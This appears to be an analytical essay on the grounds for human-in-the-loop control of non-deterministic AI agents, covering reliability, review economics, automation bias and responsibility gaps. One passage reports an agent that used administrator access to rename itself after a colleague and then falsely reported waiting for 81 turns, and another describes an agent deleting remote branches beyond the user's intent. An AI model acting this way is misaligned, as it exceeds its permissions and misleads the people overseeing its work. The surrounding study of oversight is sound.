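# Why keep a human in the loop? Reliability, accountability and values as grounds for human control of non-deterministic AI

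## What human-in-the-loop means and why it is asked for

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine does some or all of the work leading up to a decision, but a person must make or approve the decision before it takes effect. Doctors work this way with diagnostic software, judges with risk scores, and military commanders with programs that recommend targets. Now that AI systems run commands and send messages for their users, many programmers also work this way all day. The arrangement has wide support, but its supporters want different things from it.

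Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a small example. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands. In manual mode, it stops before many of these commands to show a permission prompt. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a command with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the line "This command requires approval", and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve only that command, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that kind, approve it and leave later approvals to an automatic classifier, or refuse. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt, but a file search that also deletes what it finds requires one.

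Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case more harmful than running tests, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

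One could give three reasons for requiring a person's approval before the deletion. First, the agent may have misread the request, and someone who knows what the user meant could quickly check. Second, if a colleague's work disappears, somebody has to explain why and put it right, and nobody can hold a program accountable. Third, one might think that software should not decide whether to destroy other people's work, even if it guesses correctly. The third reason seems strained when the stake is a code branch, but much less so when it is a prison sentence, where many people would give it first.

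### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

In the narrow sense, a human is in the loop only if nothing happens until that person has approved or decided. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, but the system carries on if that person looks away. When the human is off the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or watches it, as when a company's program scans CVs and video interviews and rejects applicants whom no employee ever looks at. Human oversight is the wider term for people monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system, whether they are in or on the loop.

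Some writers define the human in the loop more broadly. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition includes people whom others would place on the loop. It also deliberately includes people who cannot do the job, such as a clerk who rubber-stamps whatever the screen shows, because lawmakers regularly put people into loops without making sure that they can do anything useful there. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term more broadly still and include people who label data for an AI system.

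Mitchell and colleagues trace the practice of keeping a human in the loop to aviation, weapons control and machine learning. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, the human makes corrections that are used for further training. The user of an AI agent now has all three roles while also trying to do their own work.

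In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a working definition of oversight in general as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This measure is clear, but it is not neutral between the different reasons for keeping a human in the loop. A manager who prevents no errors but signs for every result and explains it to anyone who complains would score close to zero.

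### Varying is not the same as being wrong

People who call for a human check often start by pointing out that AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. The most familiar cause is random sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "delete" has a probability of 0.7 and "archive" 0.3, the software will pick "archive" in about three runs in ten, and the rest of the output will build on that word.

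Users can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, answers from commercial services vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals, all close to the exact sum of zero.

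The order of addition can differ between two identical requests because the load on the server changes. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up its additions. The server would return exactly the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls the set. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. For language models, Thinking Machines rejects a common explanation, that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, and points out that a chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with results identical to the last bit. Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of addition whatever the load, but this makes the model slower.

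Users also meet two kinds of variation that are not strictly non-determinism, because either the input or the model has changed. A model may respond differently to two phrasings that any person would treat as equivalent. A provider can also alter or replace a model without notice while keeping the product name, so that instructions that worked in March fail in May. Gaube and colleagues list a related difficulty for overseers, model drift, in which a model's effectiveness changes over time. This can happen even if nobody alters the model, because the cases it is used on have changed.

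None of this amounts to unreliability. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, over repeated runs and varied conditions. Ask a model for the capital of France a hundred times and it may produce twenty different sentences, all of which name Paris. A spreadsheet with a bad formula produces the same wrong total every time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency supplied a grim example of steady error with MIDAS, a program that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and then began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. As Crootof and colleagues report, an audit later found 93% of its fraud findings wrong. The trouble was not that MIDAS accused a claimant on Monday and cleared her on Tuesday. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the findings were still wrong. (The two figures do not come from an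 experiment, and the cases may have differed in other ways.)

Non-determinism strengthens the case for a human check mainly by making testing less informative. A deterministic program that passes a test on some input will pass it again. An agent that gets a task right in 99 runs out of 100 will very probably pass a single trial, but a hundred independent runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers build agents to work flexibly across many tasks, so nobody can list the possible sequences of actions beforehand, and that testing behaviour over many steps takes far more resources than testing single answers. They conclude that someone must judge an agent's actions while it runs. This argument supports a check at that point, but it would also apply to a deterministic agent, and it doesn't establish that the checker has to be human.

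### Three grounds, and what would count as success

People justify keeping a human in the loop on grounds of reliability, accountability or values, and what counts as a successful check depends on which ground they give.

The operational ground is the claim that a human check makes failures less frequent or less severe. It holds if less goes wrong with the person than without, by enough to justify the person's time. The relevant figure is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. This ground is not specific to humans, and it would justify using a second program instead if the program had a higher catch rate and cost less.

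The accountability ground is the claim that a human must be in the loop so that someone has to explain, answer for and repair what happens. The arrangement succeeds if such a person exists once harm has occurred and it is fair to turn to them. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly bear the responsibility. A person can be accountable without having caught any errors, just as a ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that he slept through.

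On the values ground, people should make certain decisions even if a machine would make them as accurately. The check succeeds if a person actually made the decision. Error rates don't affect whether it succeeds, though people may or may not be willing to accept the errors that result.

Imagining a machine that never errs helps to distinguish the three grounds. The operational ground would disappear. The accountability ground would weaken but survive, because a prisoner whom the machine rightly refused parole could still demand reasons from somebody. The values ground would be unaffected. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately than a judge, which they regard as an immense "if", the value of having a human judge might still be a reason to keep one. They see no such reason to keep a human in an automatic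 missile defence system, because incoming missiles have no dignity to protect.

Human reviewers have weaknesses that matter whether the reason for oversight is reliability, accountability or values. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests in a row, until, as Anthropic writes about its own product, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The two call for different remedies. Reducing the number of requests is the obvious remedy for fatigue, which can affect even reviewers who distrust the machine, but it does not prevent automation bias, which can occur on the very first case because the suggestion looks competent. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a slower process, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The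 more the machine does, the more the operator's skill fades, so the operator is least ready to intervene when it matters most.

These are plainly defects on the operational ground, because they make reviewers catch fewer errors. They also raise a question of fairness about accountability, since the person who has to answer for a problem may never have had a real chance to notice it. They may weaken the values ground most, because it is hard to maintain that a human made the decision if someone pressed yes by reflex.

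### Nine roles for the person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues divide this further into nine roles that a lawmaker might want the human to play. They present the list as illustrative and stress that one person often fills several roles at once. The roles and their names in the table are theirs, but the last column, which relates the roles to the three grounds, is added here.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Ground |
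|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general result to a particular case, counter bias | Operational (bias partly values) |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it malfunctions | Operational |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Accountability |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Accountability |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects | Values |
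| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about the problem | None |
| Friction | Slow the system, or its adoption, down | None |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. The corrective role is clearly operational when a human adjusts a general result to fit a particular person. For example, a program that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness should adjust the figure. Correcting bias is less clearly operational. An output may match the data it came from and still conflict with what a society considers fair, so calling it a failure requires a value judgment.

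The dignitary role has two versions. In the strong version, a decision shows respect for the person concerned simply because a human makes it, whereas an automatic decision would reduce that person to data. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find perhaps more palatable, the human makes the decision less degrading by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing an objection. Only the strong version falls entirely under the values ground. The weaker version depends on the corrective, justificatory and accountability roles, so it would lose force if a machine performed them well enough.

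Giving reasons belongs under accountability because explaining a decision to the people it affects is part of answering for it. Having a person give the reasons can also make a decision look more legitimate, whether or not those reasons are the real ones. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which found that people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or bought from elsewhere.

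Four roles (friction, warm body, interface and stand-in) fit none of the grounds. A rule that a human must approve each trade would add friction to high-frequency trading, and someone might want that even if the human never rejected a trade. Where the delay itself prevents accidents, friction overlaps with the operational ground. Warm-body roles serve the person in the loop rather than the people the system affects, so keeping truckers at the wheel protects their jobs but may lead to more deaths on the road. An interface role can exist purely for convenience, as when a customer service agent types answers into a program because that is cheaper than building a better screen. A stand-in's presence is meant to reassure people, and the stand-in need not do anything else. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason.

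The job also has to be designed differently for each role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the system reached them, but not the power to alter them. Someone who is there to take the blame may need neither. A permission prompt gives the user full power to stop a command, but rather little insight unless they can read the command and know what the agent has been doing. It suits correction by an attentive expert, but whether it suits the other roles depends on the user.

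### The reason people give and the reason that is good

Discussions of human oversight tend to merge the question of which ground people in fact rely on when they ask for a human in the loop with the question of which ground, if any, justifies having one. Answering the first does not settle the second. Every engineer in a company might sincerely want approvals in order to catch errors, yet the approvals might catch almost none. A rule that began as a concession to a trade union might also turn out to prevent accidents.

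Stated reasons are also poor evidence of actual ones. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals with a stake in keeping their jobs often argue in terms of error correction, and they include lawyers and legal academics among those who insist on a human role. In their example, an automated truck must have an alert human at the wheel. The human may be there to correct the machine's errors, to preserve a driver's job, or to take the blame, and they suspect that designers would be reluctant to admit the last reason. The actual reason matters because better software could replace the driver if the aim is to reduce errors, but would threaten the aim of preserving the job.

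A system's design sometimes hints at why a human is in the loop. American road-safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. No driver can correct anything in that time, so the handover cannot have served the operational ground, but it could shift the blame to the driver. Crootof and colleagues suggest that this may have been the intention. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the software disengaging because it could no longer handle the situation.

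Each ground needs different evidence. The most direct test of the operational ground is an experiment that plants known errors and counts how many the reviewers stop. Reports of real incidents help show whether the planted errors resemble those that do damage. Assessing the accountability ground means finding out who had to explain a harm, who bore the consequences, and whether those people had the power, information and time to act otherwise. Accuracy figures cannot confirm or refute the values ground. Surveys can establish whether people still want a human when they believe the machine is equally accurate, but whether they are right to want one is a matter for argument.

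Laws, company statements and interviews record the reasons people give for keeping a human in the loop. They should be read alongside records of use, which can show whether people act on those reasons. For example, someone may say he keeps approvals switched on to catch errors, but then approve without reading.

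## The operational argument: a check on unreliable output

The operational ground lends itself to numbers better than accountability or values do. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system's output varies from run to run, and some of it is wrong.
2. Testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions that the system might take.
3. So something must catch the remaining errors while the system runs, before they do damage.
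4. People can catch them.

The conclusion that a person should check the system's actions before they take effect does not follow from the premises as stated. The last premise would have to be that people catch enough errors to justify the effort of checking, and that no easier method would work as well. Most of the disagreement is about that stronger claim.

The premise about testing is the safest of the four. An agent that picks one of ten possible actions at each of ten steps can take ten billion different paths. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends running the same task many times because agents may respond differently each time, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. Repetition shows how steady an agent is on the tasks in the test, but not how it behaves on paths nobody thought to test.

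### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing a ten-step task, if the steps are independent and all must succeed. Even at 99% per step, a task of 69 steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds. Someone who reviews single steps will therefore find nearly all of them correct, even when about half of the finished tasks fail.

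The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured the length of a task by the time a person would need for it, and suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that length. The agent would then have a half-life. If it completed half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found a larger gap than this model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. METR had too few tasks to measure success rates such as 95% with confidence, but anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to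 know about rates at least that high.

Multiplying the steps' success rates relies on two assumptions that are not quite true: that any failed step ruins the task, and that failures are independent. Agents repair some of their mistakes, as a programmer does when a test fails, which makes the real odds of success better than the calculated ones. But an unrepaired mistake can spoil everything built on it.

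Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. These 81 failures were not independent, and a person who had to approve the name change might have prevented them all.

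Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs from start to finish to find where errors entered. In the runs where they could compare positions, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and surfaced much later. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This supports checking a plan early. But the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents make early errors and then recover.

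Average failure rates can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. At the first step the average chance of failure is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most attempts at hard tasks have failed, and the average among the attempts still running is about 3%. The risk seems to fall as the work goes on, although it is constant within every task.

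In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later gave up the constant rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. In Zhao's own estimates, no model shows clear evidence of a falling risk, and for five of the strongest models in METR's older data the risk seems to rise. In the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and Zhao concedes that the method's assumptions cannot be verified from the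 data. It therefore remains unclear whether a reviewer with limited time should concentrate on the beginning of a task or the end.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Evaluators measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k equals pᵏ. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 34.3% chance of three successes. Pass@k is useful when a user can try again and recognise a good answer, but an airline that lets the agent rebook passengers unattended should look at pass^k.

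Real agents don't have the same chance of success on every task. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of tasks and all three times on 31.2%. It always solved 15 tasks, sometimes solved 11 and never solved 22. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups. If the model had had the same chance of success on all 48 tasks, at least one success on 54.2% of them would have implied three successes on only about 1%. Random variation can explain the failures on at most the 11 tasks that the model sometimes solved. The 22 tasks that it never solved are a larger problem, and those failures would need catching even if the model gave the same answer on each run.

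A reviewer's workload depends on whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents might each succeed on 60% of tasks. One always fails on the same 40%, so its owner can learn which tasks those are and give them to a person. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so someone must check all of its work.

The broadest measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer service tasks. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, to remove the most obvious source of variation. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or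 all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months. Many models also did worse when Rabanser and colleagues merely reworded the instructions. Results were mixed on whether agents could tell their likely failures from their likely successes. This ability matters a great deal for human review, because an agent that had it would need to call a person only for the likely failures. Recent models had become better at this on the customer service tasks, but they had not improved noticeably on the general tasks, and some of the newest were worse. The customer service test is small, and a different software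 setup around the models might have produced other results.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would automatically be consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until that changes, they argue, it matters whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Someone who uses a coding assistant can discard a bad suggestion, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. This check works only if the person notices the other 10%. It also matters how success rates are measured, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published rates for too often coming from a single run.

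### When a review pays

A short calculation shows what the person has to achieve. Let e be the share of actions that are wrong and L the average loss when a wrong action goes through. Without a review, the expected loss per action is e·L. A reviewer with catch rate d stops that share of the wrong actions, which saves e·d·L. But the reviewer also refuses a share f of the correct actions, at a cost R each time for delay or lost work, and this adds (1 − e)·f·R. Finally, every review costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. Review pays when

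e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·R + c.

Suppose 2% of actions are wrong, a wrong action costs $1,000, and the reviewer catches half of them. The reviewer also refuses 1% of correct actions at $20 each, and each review costs $2. Review then saves $10 per action and costs about $2.20, for a net gain of about $7.80. If the system improves until only 0.2% of its actions are wrong, review saves $1 per action and still costs about $2.20, for a net loss of about $1.20. These figures and those in the table are invented, and the table keeps f at 1% and R at $20.

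| Case | Wrong actions | Loss per wrong action | Catch rate | Cost per review | Net result per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2% | $1,000 | 50% | $2 | +$7.80 |
| Original system, inattentive reviewer | 2% | $1,000 | 10% | $2 | −$0.20 |
| Improved system | 0.2% | $1,000 | 50% | $2 | −$1.20 |
| Improved system, larger loss | 0.2% | $100,000 | 50% | $2 | +$97.80 |
| Improved system, automated checker | 0.2% | $1,000 | 40% | $0.01 | +$0.59 |

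The case for human review weakens as systems improve. With these costs, review breaks even when about 0.44% of actions are wrong, or one in 227. Just below that rate, better reviewers could still make review worthwhile. At 0.2%, even a reviewer who caught every error would lose money, because the errors cost an average of only $2 per action, less than the review itself. However, an improving agent may also be given harder work, in which case its error rate might not fall.

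At an error rate of 0.2%, human review is worth its cost again once a wrong action costs more than about $2,200. Irreversible actions tend to cause large losses because L includes the cost of repair, and deleting a file that has a backup costs far less than deleting one that doesn't. The same reasoning supports Claude Code's practice of letting most commands that only read files run without a prompt. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make a similar argument from philosophy in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They argue that no single rate of correct results makes a system reliable enough to believe, because the required rate depends on the moral stakes. Averages are a poor guide when one rare error could ruin a company or kill someone. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and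 causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

The inequality applies to any checker, human or automated. An automated checker with a lower catch rate can still be the better choice because it costs so little, as the last row shows. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that such checks could be effective. They used a language model to annotate failures, and its labels suggest that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached 74% of them, and human review 33%. These are a model's judgments about old records, and nobody reran the agents with either check in place. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the sample also lacks the cases where human approval looks most attractive.

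Once a cheap automated checker is in place, the value of human review depends on how many of the remaining errors the human catches. Suppose 2% of the original system's actions are wrong and the checker catches 40% of those errors. If the human then catches half of the rest, the second review still gains a little under $4 per action. If the two tend to miss the same errors, so that the human catches less than about 18% of the rest, the second review loses money.

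A reviewer must prevent the damage as well as notice the error. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response in any run fully removed the faulty belief or plan. Often the system changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A human who rejects a command but lets the agent continue with the same mistaken plan may achieve no more, so d should count only errors that the reviewer prevents from doing harm.

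### Reviewers who vary, tire and forget

Human reviewers are non-deterministic too. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) mentions research which found that radiologists judge prostate images more pessimistically later in the day. It would be odd to distrust a machine because it varies but trust a person who also does. Still, a reviewer who varies can be a useful check, because two unreliable checkers can do better than one if they fail on different cases.

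The reviewer must be able to tell wrong actions from correct ones. A coin toss also catches 50% of wrong actions, but it refuses half of the correct ones. In the original example, at $2 per toss, this would turn the $7.80 gain into a $1.80 loss. Reports of a catch rate should therefore include the rate of wrong refusals.

The catch rate also depends on the reviewer. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. They conclude that reliability is a property of the person and the machine together. A software company therefore cannot state one catch rate for its approval prompt. It has to get its figures from experiments with the people who will do the reviewing.

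A more damaging objection is that the inequality treats the catch rate, d, as fixed. If Bainbridge's irony of automation holds for reviewers, d falls as the error rate, e, falls. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors and its reviewer, seeing so few, catches 25% of them instead of 50%, the benefit of review shrinks to a twentieth of what it was.

Mitchell and colleagues collect early signs of this among users of AI agents. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They rely on the agent too much especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example in a new programming language. Beginners may never acquire the skill a reviewer needs. Much of this evidence consists of self-reports or comes from other kinds of automation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect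 than for its size. As remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training that helps people recognise their own fatigue, and rotation of reviewers. All of these raise c, so they are worthwhile only if d rises enough. We need usage records to find out how attentively people approve requests in practice.

People may catch errors that no automated check was built for, which is a good reason to keep human review even if a program could do the job more cheaply. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows whether that includes the copies on the server, but an automated checker cannot find this out if the user never wrote it down. A human reviewer may also have different blind spots from the agent. Wang and colleagues cite work suggesting that a verifier adds little if it has the same information as the agent it checks.

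This reply supports asking people about their intentions and about unusual situations. It is a much weaker argument for having them approve every command, because an automated checker could handle the familiar dangers and pass the rest to a person. A person's advantage in knowledge also helps only if they read and understand the request.

### The human as an oracle

So far the reviewer has only approved or refused. Chiodo and colleagues compare this with other ways of involving a person by using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can put a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their version the program is the AI system and the oracle is the human, who isn't assumed to be correct or consistent. The human answers the questions that the developer could not write a program to answer, since a developer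 who knew how to compute the answers would have built that into the machine.

Their classification depends on "real queries", questions put to the person whose answers can change the possible outcomes of the computation. The power to stop the machine does not count. *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries, and the person can only let the machine finish or halt it. An *endpoint action* has one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. An *involved interaction* has several, with no limit fixed in advance.

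For example, a route planner might propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the choice of destination onwards. A permission prompt is harder to classify because it depends on what happens after a refusal. If refusal ends the run, approving commands is trivial monitoring, however many prompts appear. If the agent tries something else after a refusal, the user's answers shape the result, and this is an involved interaction.

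Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interactions, because more problems can be solved with the same human and each question gives some insight into what the machine is doing. But their definitions don't account for human fatigue, since an oracle is as good on its thousandth call as on its first. They do list fatigue when they discuss failures, along with bad interfaces, too little time to react, faulty machines and outside pressure. The mathematics also leaves out how people take in information. Twenty yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

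They also describe a trade-off between explainability and responsibility. When a person answers many questions along the way, the single opaque computation breaks up into smaller ones, with a visible question and answer between them. This makes the result easier to explain, but it also entangles the human and machine contributions, so if the result causes harm, it is hard to tell which decision was at fault. When a person gives only a single approval at the end, it is easy to see who approved what, but most of the process remains hidden, even from the approver.

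Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong, since they argue for it informally from entanglement and do not derive it from the definitions. In principle, investigators could replay a run with one human answer changed and see whether the harm still occurred. With a non-deterministic system, they would need many replays to separate the effect of the answer from chance. A company that wants fewer errors may accept that blame is harder to assign. A company that mainly wants an identifiable person to be responsible for the decision has a reason to prefer the single approval, even though that reviewer is less able to catch errors.

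## The accountability argument: someone who answers

Investigators can learn from the name on an approval whom to ask, but not what that person owes. After an AI system does harm, people may want an explanation, someone to blame, compensation, or someone with the power to put things right. "Accountability" can mean any of these. Those who argue for a human in the loop often assume that one person should meet all four demands, and that this person must have been present when the system acted.

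Suppose the agent told to "clean up old branches" deletes a colleague's work from the server after its user presses yes. The user can explain what he meant and why he approved the command. If he didn't read it, he may deserve some blame. But his employer is more likely to bear the cost of the lost work, and only an administrator with a backup can restore it.

An organisation can pay compensation whether or not it had anyone in the loop. Repairs also depend mostly on the organisation, since someone who approves individual commands may have no power to recover data or change the system. Explanations can largely come from records. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that a bureaucracy explains its decisions by giving selected reasons at a level people can use, and nobody expects it to describe what happened in its officials' brains. The exception is a decision that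 rests on someone's judgment, such as a judge's sentence, because the judge can give her own reasons for it only if she had some when she passed it.

Blame is the hardest of the four for an organisation to supply. Kroll holds that corporations can bear moral responsibility, but punishment affects a person much more directly. That person need not have been present when the decision was made. A manager who released a system she knew was untested may deserve more blame than anyone who was watching it when it failed.

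The first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows that explanation, liability and reform can follow a failure without anyone taking the blame. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, software that was needed only on the ground crashed while converting a number that was too large for the new format. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, too quickly for a human in the loop to help. Direct losses were about $370 million. As Kroll recounts, an inquiry board explained the failure in detail, the European Space Agency was liable for the cost, and engineering practices changed. But the board spread responsibility over programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no individual or team took the blame.

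Kroll warns against treating liability, the duty to pay, as a substitute for accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. Accountability therefore requires settling who answers, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A permission prompt settles at most who answers. It leaves open whether the user answers to his employer, to the colleague who lost the work, or to both.

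### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that machines leave nobody to blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet this condition.
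3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
4. Society will not give these machines up, so it has to deal with the gap.

With ordinary products, control passes from the maker to the user through the operating manual, which may be unwritten. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but Matthias argues that a statistical fact doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible.

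He considers a human check only in passing. His example is a program that detects lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast. The user of a coding agent is present, which removes the first obstacle, but the agent may still have better information than the user or work too fast to supervise.

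The second premise is the weak point. A company that releases an agent with a 1% failure rate cannot predict which runs will fail, but it can predict that some will. People are routinely responsible for risks that they knowingly impose on others. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be at fault for failing to warn buyers, but he treats this as a separate point. In practice it is often the main one, because it concerns who accepted the risk and whether that was reasonable. The remaining gap is harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. As Matthias himself describes, society already deals with such accidents by blaming nobody and spreading the cost through insurance or taxes. It is harder to say whether that is acceptable when machines cause such accidents regularly.

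Non-determinism also gives developers an excuse for errors. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers have long passed off errors as "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard, and argue that statistical errors and non-deterministic outputs make the excuse more plausible. In their example, the developers of a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94% can present each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. Some errors may be unavoidable, but somebody still chose to let the outputs take effect without a check.

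### Autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error and had reasons for what it did, though not reasons that could justify it. His argument has five steps:

1. War can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
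2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine the machine's choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

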